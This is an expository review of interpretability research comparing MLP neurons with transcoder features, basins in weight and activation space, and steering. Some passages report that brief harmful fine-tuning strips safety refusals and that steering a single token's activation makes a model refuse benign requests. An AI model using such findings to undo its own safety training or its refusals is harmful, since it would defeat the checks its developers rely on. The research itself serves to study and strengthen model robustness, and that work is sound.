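The share of feature activations that come from neuron features depends on the layer and the threshold. It was 38–83% two-thirds of the way through the models with a threshold of 0.6, and 14–59% averaged over the second half of the layers with a threshold of 0.7. Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of the activations, because they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 7% of the features in the later layers and 53% of the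 activations.

Ye and colleagues found that only 3.2% of the transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B matched a neuron. They examined a single middle layer, required a similarity of 0.9 and counted features instead of activations, so the results don't really conflict.

#### Stability and the Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested which transcoder features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B recur between training runs. In TopK transcoders with about 262,000 features, 20,400 features had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. A dictionary with a million features had only 22,000 matches. Many of the remaining features had stayed close to their random starting values.

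This suggests that much of a large dictionary is arbitrary, but JumpReLU transcoders differed. About 67,000 of their features recurred, although they had only 13,000 neuron features. Most of the stable features were therefore not neuron features, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave the same value, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. The test somewhat favours neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a copy of a neuron reproduces one of these terms. But a feature that correctly combined several neurons should also have agreed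 with the sum. The low similarity for the full transcoder also means that it responds to small changes quite differently from the MLP.

Earlier researchers had traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition ability to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing all of them cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 features that closely resembled the neurons left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so they regard these as artefacts of training. But removing the 24 as well as the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, which suggests that the 24 can work as a backup.

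### Replacement and reconstruction

There are two ways to measure how well a set of units stands in for an MLP layer. Reconstruction compares the layer's real output y with the substitute's output ŷ, for example through the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = |y − ŷ|² / |y − ȳ|²

where ȳ is the average output and both squared distances are averages over many tokens. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and a substitute that always gives the average output has an FVU of 1.

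Replacement puts the substitute into the model and compares the new probabilities q for the next token with the original ones, p:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

Suppose the original model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%. If a substitute changes these probabilities to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is about 0.04, and if it changes them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37.

A substitute can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the layer's output is (1, 3) and later layers use only the first coordinate. Replacing the output with (1, 0) gives a squared error of 9 but doesn't change the predictions. Replacing it with (0.5, 3) gives a squared error of only 0.25 but can change the predictions, because it halves the coordinate that later layers use.

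Shabalin and Piotrowski built a substitute by keeping only the strongest few dozen neurons on each token. In Gemma 3 4B this worked badly at first, with an FVU above 1, probably because the model rescales the MLP's output. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a higher FVU, and the same pattern appeared in other models. Adding further corrections reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders partly learn to reproduce details of the output that hardly affect the model's predictions.

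The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, and a transcoder with similar extra training might do as well. The correction is also an unexplained part of the substitute, and it adds about 6.6 million numbers per layer in Gemma 3 4B.

KL divergence is the more relevant measure for explaining behaviour because it depends on what the model predicts. But it is averaged over ordinary web text, so a part of the output that matters only in a few long, hostile conversations would barely affect it. Reconstruction error includes that part whether or not the model is using it at the time. Neither measure shows that people can understand the units. *SAEBench* points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still provide no insight.

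Neurons also did worse than some transcoders on the replacement score, a measure designed for attribution graphs. The score reflects how much of the influence on an answer passes through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Weak activations and two-word phrases

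Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a language model could tell units apart. They showed it ten passages that activated one unit, ten that activated another, and one more passage, and asked which unit the last one belonged to. When all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, neurons and transcoder features scored about the same. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, neurons scored noticeably lower than features. Transcoder features that resemble neurons typically fire only about a third as often as those neurons, so a transcoder may keep a neuron's main role and drop some of its weaker ones.

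They also repeated the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder features in all eight models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average AUROC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for features. The tasks on which features consistently did better involved two-word phrases.

The researchers collected 1,500 phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, they found the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished text containing the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then looked up the passage that activated this unit most. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons.

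Probes on neurons still reached an average AUROC of 0.988 on these phrases. But an accurate probe doesn't imply that any neuron represents the phrase, because a neuron may respond more to "social security" than to either word alone and still respond most to something unrelated. The 75.6% figure comes from a single transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7% of the phrases and an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

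Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, each with several meanings. The transcoder had features specific to red, which combined two to four neurons.

### Recalling and erasing facts

The most favourable results for features come from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B factual questions, ablated the units that seemed responsible for each answer, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They also had GPT-4o-mini predict the units' activations and correlated the predictions with the real values.

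| Unit | Fall in probability (2B, 9B) | Correlation (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85%, 84% | 0.63, 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 73%, 78% | 0.58, 0.64 |
| Neurons | 45%, 43% | 0.18, 0.13 |

Features of the MLP activations are the fairer comparison for neurons, since a residual stream feature can contain information from all earlier layers. Even these features clearly outperformed neurons. But Chen and colleagues ablated features by replacing the model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction that left those features out. Unless they also restored the reconstruction error, that error caused some of the fall in probability. They also chose features by the strength of their activation and neurons by an older method for locating knowledge, so a better way of choosing neurons might have narrowed the gap. The difference in correlations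 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the ablation.

For the erasure test, they trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to erase these facts by setting weights to zero. Editing guided by features made the models fail on about 80% of questions about the facts, compared with 65% for editing guided by neurons. On reworded questions, the failure rates were about 70% with features and 25% with neurons. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the feature-based edit, but only 20% after the neuron-based one.

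The neuron-based edit was a weak baseline because it removed each selected neuron's entire output vector, which damaged much more than the private facts. The feature-based edit could instead set individual weights to zero. Those weights also belong to neurons, so the features determined which parts of which neurons to change. The features' advantage in this test comes from some mixture of using features rather than neurons and making a more precise edit.

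### Why the comparisons disagree

Many of the results look less contradictory given the layers they come from. The test with two-word phrases used the first six layers, where the same model's transcoder has few neuron features. The tests of stability and Jacobians that favour neurons come mostly from the second half of the network.

How specific a concept is also matters. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, far too few for every common phrase to have its own, while a dictionary of 262,144 features has room for many of them. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 92,000 neurons per layer, neurons alone matched 20.1% of the phrases. Part of the advantage of features may therefore come from having more units. Whether a subject is plural is a much broader distinction that matters in nearly every sentence, so the model can dedicate neurons to it. Neurons work well for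 verb agreement, but that may not carry over to facts about one person or place, which are closer to phrases in how specific they are.

An engineer looking for what pushes a hostile chatbot towards an insult could sensibly start with neurons, because the cause probably involves strong activations in late layers. A feature may be better for recognising a specific phrase that starts the quarrel, or for monitoring that requires interpreting weak activations as well as strong ones.

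Shabalin and Piotrowski used neurons to reduce a comparable failure in Gemma 3 27B. When they gave the model impossible puzzles and had the user reject its answers, it often expressed distress. They used a steering vector for distress to find 41 related neurons, then multiplied those neurons' output vectors by −4. The share of conversations with a frustration rating of at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same to three decimal places. They do not expect this edit to work better than removing a single direction from the model's weights, which is simpler. They also needed examples of the distress to find the neurons, so the experiment is evidence that neurons can help repair a known failure, but not that studying neurons would have revealed it in advance.

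## What a basin is, and basins in the space of weights

Repeatedly replacing a number x with tanh(2x) shows what a basin is. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the values are 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, and then barely change. Starting from −0.1, the values are the same but negative, and they settle near −0.96.

The two end values, 0.96 and −0.96, are attractors. Every positive number leads to 0.96, so the positive numbers form its basin, and the negative numbers form the basin of −0.96. Zero is the boundary between them. A process that starts at exactly zero stays there, but the slope of tanh(2x) at zero is 2, so any small deviation roughly doubles at each step. Near 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so deviations shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step.

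Researchers can test for basins without knowing the equation by pushing the system. Suppose x has settled at 0.96. If they push it down to 0.5, it climbs back, but if they push it to −0.1, it moves to −0.96. By trying pushes in between, they can locate the boundary at zero. A real basin should show all three results: a return after a small push, a switch after a large one, and a boundary in between. A return alone is not very informative. With tanh(0.5x), for example, x returns to zero after any push because there is no other state for it to settle in.

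A cluster of end states does not by itself satisfy any of these tests. Suppose x never changes, and half of the starting values lie near 0.96 and the other half near −0.96. The end values form the same two clusters as before, but if we push x from 0.96 to 0.8, it stays at 0.8. Conversations that end in two groups may likewise have started in two groups.

### Weights, activations and conversations

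The process that repeats is different for weights, activations and conversations, and some of these processes are more like the tanh example than others.

| What moves | Repeated process | Where the analogy is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training step, which changes the weights to lower the loss | Each step uses different data, and training stops after a finite number of steps |
| Activations in one forward pass | A layer's update of the residual stream | Each layer has its own weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has only 32 layers |
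| The text of a conversation | A reply, which becomes part of the next input | The text keeps growing, the model samples its words at random, and the user adds new text |

The analogy is weakest for activations, because the rule changes at every step and the process ends before it is clear where it would have settled. Conversations are closer to the tanh example in that the same network writes every reply. Finding a basin of one kind is not evidence for a basin of another kind. The rest of this discussion is about weights.

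### Loss landscapes

A loss landscape treats a model's loss as a height above a space with one axis for each weight. With a single weight w, the loss might be

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hill of height 1 between them. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weight a little way downhill. If the steps are small enough, it takes positive starting values to 1 and negative ones to −1, so there are two basins, as in the tanh example. But researchers often use "basin" for the low region around a minimum instead. If "low" means a loss below 0.1, the region around 1 runs only from about 0.83 to 1.15.

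Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, applied the push test to training. They trained a small image classifier for a while, copied it, pushed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. They then measured the barrier between the two trained copies, which is how far the loss along the straight line between them rises above the losses at its ends. In the example above, the barrier between 1 and −1 is 1. If there is no barrier, the copies have reached the same basin.

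At the very start of training, a push to a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins. The same pushes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large pushes, about a tenth of the scale of the network's initial random weights, produced a barrier. These basins therefore pass the tests, and the push needed to leave them grows during training. For the language models BERT and OLMo, however, more pre-training sometimes made it easier for a push to send fine-tuning to a different basin.

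Two solutions can be joined by a curved path of low loss even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier. For example, with two weights x and y and the loss (x² + y² − 1)², the straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses a barrier of height 1 at the origin, but the loss is zero everywhere on the unit circle, which passes through both points. Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that curved paths of this kind may connect most or all of the minima of large networks.

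Reordering a layer's neurons, along with all their weights, also gives a different point in the landscape but the same model. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports results that suggest there may be only one basin if we ignore such reorderings, though this pattern was absent early in training. The number of basins therefore depends partly on which differences between networks researchers count.

### The learning coefficient

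Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a measure of how broad a low region is. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a way to estimate λ around the particular minimum that training has found.

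Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², and w₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, the region is a strip with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold but the strip only tenfold. A lower λ means that more settings of the weights work almost equally well.

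The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a similar example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan. If the loss is the sum of the squares of ten weights, λ is 5, and if the sum includes only eight of them, λ is 4. In such simple cases, 2λ is the number of weights that affect the loss.

The theory also predicts which region a Bayesian learner will favour. Such a learner gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, it prefers the region with the lowest value of

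n · L + λ · ln n

where L is the loss in that region. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.12 and λ = 4, and region B has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, A scores about 148 and B about 238, so the learner prefers A, the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, A scores about 1,237 and B about 1,184, so it switches to B, which is more accurate.

Real models learn by gradient descent, and Murfet acknowledges that no rigorous argument shows that the prediction holds for them. Murfet's group did find distinct stages in the training of transformers with about three million parameters, but is unsure whether the idea is relevant to very large models.

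For explaining behaviour, λ has a more basic problem. Two chatbots could each stay polite in 95 of 100 test conversations but lose their temper in a different five. Their average loss might be identical, so the low region would include both. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the ordinary loss with a behavioural loss, the average over a dataset of

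|f(x) − f*(x)|²

where f*(x) is the original model's output for input x and f(x) is the output after a change to the weights. It is zero only if the outputs match on every input in the dataset. This would separate the two chatbots, provided that the dataset included the conversations on which they differ.

### Flat regions in large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, looked for basins in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added random noise to all of a model's weights, then tested its basic knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (here, whether it refuses harmful requests). In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for basic knowledge and mathematics did not change at all with noise of up to 0.0015 per weight. The coding score fell slowly at first and then collapsed:

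| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Larger models tolerated more noise. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

Chen and colleagues propose that pre-training creates a broad basin for basic abilities, and that fine-tuning then adds nearby basins for safety, mathematics and coding. The safety basin was about as wide as the basic one in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in a Mistral model, which may therefore lose its safety training more easily. They measured these basins only in models that had already been fine-tuned, so they did not observe fine-tuning creating them.

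They also did not train the noisy models further to see whether the weights would return. They found flat regions with an edge, which is less than the push tests require.

The flatness depends on the scoring too. Suppose a model's logit for "are" is 4 higher than its logit for "is", and noise reduces the gap to 1. The probability of "are" falls from 98% to 73%, but the model still picks "are" and is scored as fully correct. When Chen and colleagues scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. They argue that the basins are more than an effect of right-or-wrong scoring, because noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B still refused a request for help with hacking, though they worded the refusal differently.

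#### Random noise and real training

Training does not push the weights in random directions. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251

and Qwen2.5-7B still scored at least 0.9 for safety at this level of noise. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, moved it by at most 3.1. Training on harmful requests quickly destroyed its refusals, although Chen and colleagues report a distance of only 0.07 for such training.

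Such a short move can do more damage than a long random one because the weight space has so many directions. A random push of length 251 is spread over 7 billion directions and typically moves the weights only 0.003 in any particular one. If harmful training moves them 0.07 in a single damaging direction, it goes more than 20 times as far in that direction as the random push does. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction and found that every ability collapsed after a very small step along it.

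Training can also move the weights farther than the random noise above and still produce a capable model, as it did when DeepSeek retrained a Qwen mathematics model and moved its weights by 359. An engineer planning to train a model would therefore learn more by testing it along the direction the training will take than by measuring its basin with random noise.

#### A bound on the damage

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much damage fine-tuning can do. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of the original model, σ the noise per weight, and D the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model is then at least

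Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.001 leaves a score of at least 0.83. After a move of 0.01 the guarantee is only 0.02, and the Alpaca runs moved the model between 0.25 and 3.1. The bound is so weak because it has to cover the worst possible direction. It also applies to copies with added noise, whereas a company would normally deploy the model without it.

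If p stays the same, doubling σ doubles the distance the bound allows. To widen the basin, Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, this model's loss on text like its pre-training data rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The loss of a model with ordinary pre-training rose more, from 2.94 to 3.49. This is better evidence than the bound that basins are useful, because the researchers changed the basin and the model forgot less.

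Basin width may also help predict the effects of harmful training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes VISAGE, a score for the size of a model's safety basin, and reports that models with higher scores need more harmful data before their safety training fails.

### Two algorithms in one basin

The forum essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* uses grokking to argue that basins in the loss landscape don't each correspond to one algorithm. If they did, finding a model's basin would explain much about its answers. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new questions correctly. A standard example is a small transformer that learns to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

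When researchers examined such networks, they found that the parts that carry out the general method begin to form almost at the start of training. This suggests that the network does not first settle in a basin for memorisation and only later find a path to a basin for the general method. For a long time memorisation determines nearly all of the output, so the loss gives little sign that the general method is developing. The essay leaves open whether the same is true of large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data.

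One reply to the essay cites studies of larger networks in which models with no barrier on the straight line between them tended to work in similar ways. Models that worked differently could still be joined by a curved path of low loss, like the two points on the circle. If these findings hold generally, a straight-line test could show that two models probably use different mechanisms, but not what those mechanisms are.

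Another reply defines a basin more strictly, as a set of weights that all implement exactly the same algorithm. Under this definition, the network passes through dozens of basins as it adds and removes small pieces of circuitry. The definition is consistent, but it makes the link between basins and algorithms true by definition. Researchers would need to know a network's algorithm before they could tell which basin it is in.

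### Deriving features from the loss landscape

Training changes a model only to lower its loss, so the features the model learns must depend on the loss landscape. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use the landscape to find those features. If many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, some of what researchers see inside a model is irrelevant, and removing it might reveal the features.

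In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version. For each layer, their method finds the directions in which the activations vary, discards those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then uses the Jacobian from this layer to the next to choose new axes. The aim is for each axis to affect as few of the next layer's features as possible. The method also drops axes that have no effect on the next layer.

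Suppose a layer has two activations, and the second varies ten times as much as the first, but the next layer depends only on the first. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much they vary, would put the second activation at the top, while the local interaction basis would discard it.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. In one that sorted photographs into ten classes, it found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. The last layer's direction separated them almost as well as the network's own output, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.946. When the researchers set the value along this direction to its average for the correct group, the network's accuracy over all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what the direction does.

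In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA gave much the same result. Most of the other directions the researchers examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate activations. The connections between directions were hardly sparser than with PCA. Apollo Research called the work "mostly a negative result".

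Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, which rules out superposition. This is plausible because they applied the method to the residual stream, where even Linsefors, who doubts that there is much superposition among neurons, expects superposition. They tested only one method on two small language models, so a different method might still extract information about features from the loss landscape.

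In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use the landscape to compare inputs instead. They vary a model's weights slightly within a region of low loss and record how the loss on each input changes. If the losses on two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same weights for both. The method separated addition from division in a small transformer and grouped photographs by subject in InceptionV1. The paper does not test the method on a language model, but it might identify other texts that such a model treats like a known hostile conversation.

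### Predicting the effects of further training

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune its polite chatbot on records of customer complaints. Its engineers could add noise to the weights to estimate roughly how fragile the chatbot's politeness is compared with its other abilities. They could then do a short trial run to see which direction the training moves the weights, and test how far the weights can move in that direction before the chatbot becomes rude. They could run these tests without knowing which neurons or features make it polite.

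The same measurements would not explain why the chatbot became hostile at turn forty of a conversation. Its weights had not changed since turn two, so they were still at the same point in the basin.

Chen and colleagues offer one link between weights and text. Replacing a token changes the first layer's activations in the same way as some change to the embedding weights would. A model that tolerates that weight change should therefore tolerate the new token. But this works only for tokens with very similar embeddings, such as "hi" with and without a space in front. Forty turns of argument change the input far more than that. To explain their effect, researchers have to study the activations and the text, because these are what change during the conversation.

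## Basins among a model's internal activations

A language model usually keeps writing coherent text after researchers change its activations by a large amount. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) had Gemma 2 9B continue "The other day I met someone who" while they turned its activations 30 degrees towards a direction for poverty. A turn of that size moves a vector by about half its length. The model wrote that the person "was so poor that he had no money to buy food". The topic had changed, but the sentence was still grammatical and made sense.

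Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers push disturbed activations back towards states from which the model can write normally. They compare this to the way a dead trout can move upstream in turbulent water. If they are right, activations have basins in roughly the same sense as in the tanh example.

Models sometimes also recover in the text they write. AE Studio's *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that drift off topic, write something like "wait, that's not right" and try again. Ablating 26 learned features that respond to off-topic text made these new attempts 25% less frequent. This kind of recovery takes many tokens, whereas the basins discussed here would act while the model processes a single token.

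### Plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an *Interim research report* on GPT-2, found that small changes to an early activation barely affect the model's output. They called these insensitive regions activation plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the edges of such regions by moving gradually from one real activation to another. If A and B are the activations at the last token of two prompts, and F(X) is the model's final-layer output when X replaces A, they measured

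d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

as α rose from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In untrained models it changed at a steady rate. The jump became sharper during training and in larger models, though Gemma models were an exception.

A plateau is weak evidence of a repair mechanism. Any model that answers well has to give nearly the same output for many slightly different inputs, so we should expect some insensitivity. But plateaus do not surround every point in activation space. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found none around artificial activations assembled from learned features. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues,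 2025) provides more direct evidence of repair. It reports that in five of seven major families of open models, layers partly correct what the previous layer wrote.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP layers. Holding the outputs of those layers fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer, and more neurons switched on or off near an edge than elsewhere. The neurons therefore produce the plateaus, and a basin would be a description of what many neurons do together.

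### Sending a circle through the layers

Finlayson and colleagues start from an activation x and choose a direction u, of length one and perpendicular to x. They then form a circle of activations

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length one. If x = (3, 0) and u = (0, 1), the point at 30 degrees is (2.6, 1.5), which also has length 3. They send every point on the circle through several layers and measure its speed, which is how far the output moves for each small step around the circle. Where the speed is low, the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together compared with the rest of the circle. Where it is high, they pull them apart.

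The function tanh(2x) shows why this could reveal basins. Its slope is low near each attractor and high at the boundary, so someone who did not know the equation could find both basins by measuring the slope. However, low speed on the circle shows only that nearby activations end up relatively close together, not that a disturbed activation returns to where it was.

To find out whether real activations are special, the researchers made synthetic ones. The most realistic kind, which they call Gaussian, had the same average and correlations between coordinates as real activations. Gaussian activations differed from real ones in two ways.

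Real activations usually grew somewhat longer as they passed through a block of layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. On a circle through two real activations, a barrier of high speed separated them, whereas two synthetic activations generally shared one basin. The table gives the AUROC for telling real activations from Gaussian ones using each of these differences.

| Model | Growth in length, best layer | Growth in length, worst layer | Height of the barrier |
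|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

Growth in length is close to chance in some layers, mostly the first or last ones. The barrier is the more useful sign because it concerns the boundary between basins. Basins also seem to be numerous, since the pairs came from random places in random documents and typically had a barrier between them. Such a basin may correspond to something as narrow as a particular word, and is much smaller than a mood or a personality.

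The closest test of whether activations return to a basin followed synthetic activations through later layers. Their growth rate gradually approached that of real activations, as expected if later layers correct errors. But two activations can grow at the same rate without being near each other. In some experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except a marker for its beginning, to isolate the MLP layers. The growth results were similar with the text left in, but maps made without context are of limited use for explaining a long conversation.

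### Refusal and language

The barriers between random activations reveal little about behaviour, so Finlayson and colleagues studied directions with known effects. For refusal, they took the difference between Llama 3 8B Instruct's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then mapped the speed along this direction at each token of the model's replies.

When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", the activations lay in one basin. Many tokens also had a second, shallower basin further along the refusal direction. When the model refused to explain how to poison someone, the activations lay in the refusal basin. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the activations of the reply's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering.

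This demonstration is striking, but it consists of a few example replies, with no count of how often the push works. The persistence also has a simpler explanation than a basin that traps activations. The network computes new activations for every token, and once a reply begins as a refusal, more refusal is the most likely continuation. Attention can also carry information from the altered first token to later ones. The basin could explain why one large push was enough to start the refusal, while the text and attention kept it going.

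For languages, the researchers averaged activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted the averages from each other. A map along the two resulting directions showed three basins, each containing the activations from one language. The English basin was by far the largest, which fits with English being the main language of the training data, and the Chinese and Greek basins divided the rest of the map. Along the line from English to Chinese, the script of the model's most likely next token mostly switched at the boundary between the two basins.

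### Choosing how hard to steer

If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed steering strength should fail on tokens where it stops short of the target basin or overshoots it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering English text towards Chinese. For each token, their adaptive method finds the point of lowest speed in a neighbouring basin along the steering direction and sets the strength so that the activation lands there. It does not change activations that are already on the Chinese side.

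They compared this with the plain difference between the language averages, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English Wikipedia tokens, and the best possible strength for each token. They tested on 10,000 other tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

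| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | FineWeb: Chinese | FineWeb: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's introduction describes the gain as a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens. This is the relative reduction on FineWeb, where their share fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 8.18% to 6.61%. On Wikipedia the relative reduction was under 6%. Ordinary tuning had already cut the FineWeb share by more than 10 points. The adaptive method closed about 37% of the remaining gap to the result at the best possible strength on FineWeb and 9% on Wikipedia.

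The gain is small but statistically reliable, and larger on the kind of text that the tuning had not used, which is what an engineer who cares about unfamiliar conversations would want. The gain is also the paper's best evidence that basins affect behaviour, because the researchers predicted it from their maps.

But the paper compared the basin method only with fixed strengths. A simpler adaptive method could choose the strength that brings each token's projection to the Chinese average, without looking for a basin. Unless the basin method beats that, some of its advantage may come from choosing a strength for each token. Language is also an easy case, because Chinese can be recognised from one token, so anyone could try several strengths and keep the best. Choosing a strength from the basins would be more useful for something like hostility, which may take a whole reply to recognise, but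 the paper does not test such a case.

Ferreira da Silva reports similar evidence from Qwen3 in a forum comment. Steering from English to Mandarin worked best at an angle of about 20 degrees, where roughly 80% of the output was Mandarin. The disturbance to later layers peaked at about the same angle, and the output began to change at about the angle where the disturbance first became noticeable. This supports the idea that researchers can use the model's internal response to find a suitable steering strength.

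Simpler methods than mapping basins may predict whether steering along a direction will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of how well the contrasting examples separate correlate strongly with the success of steering. A basin map therefore has to improve on those measures to be worth the extra computation.

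### Are feature directions special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether the edges of a plateau are closer in directions that correspond to features. Superposition gives a reason to expect this, because a model that computes with overlapping concepts has to suppress interference between them while still responding to each one.

The researchers turned an activation at layer 2 towards one direction, then towards another, and then towards mixtures of the two. For each, they found the smallest push that changed a late layer by more than a set amount. Let A and B be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and let a and b be the two components of a mixed push that is just large enough. They fitted the equation

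(a/A)^p + (b/B)^p = 1

to the measurements. Suppose a push of length 1 is enough along either direction alone. An equal mixture then needs a length of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2 this is 1, so the original directions are no more effective than their mixtures. With p = 2.4 it is 1.06, and for very large p it approaches 1.41.

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Average p |
|---|---|
| From contrasting examples, such as male and female | 2.42 |
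| Learned features that fire most often | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for directions from contrasting examples held in five other models. When the researchers gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell towards 2. The random differences are a good control because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept.

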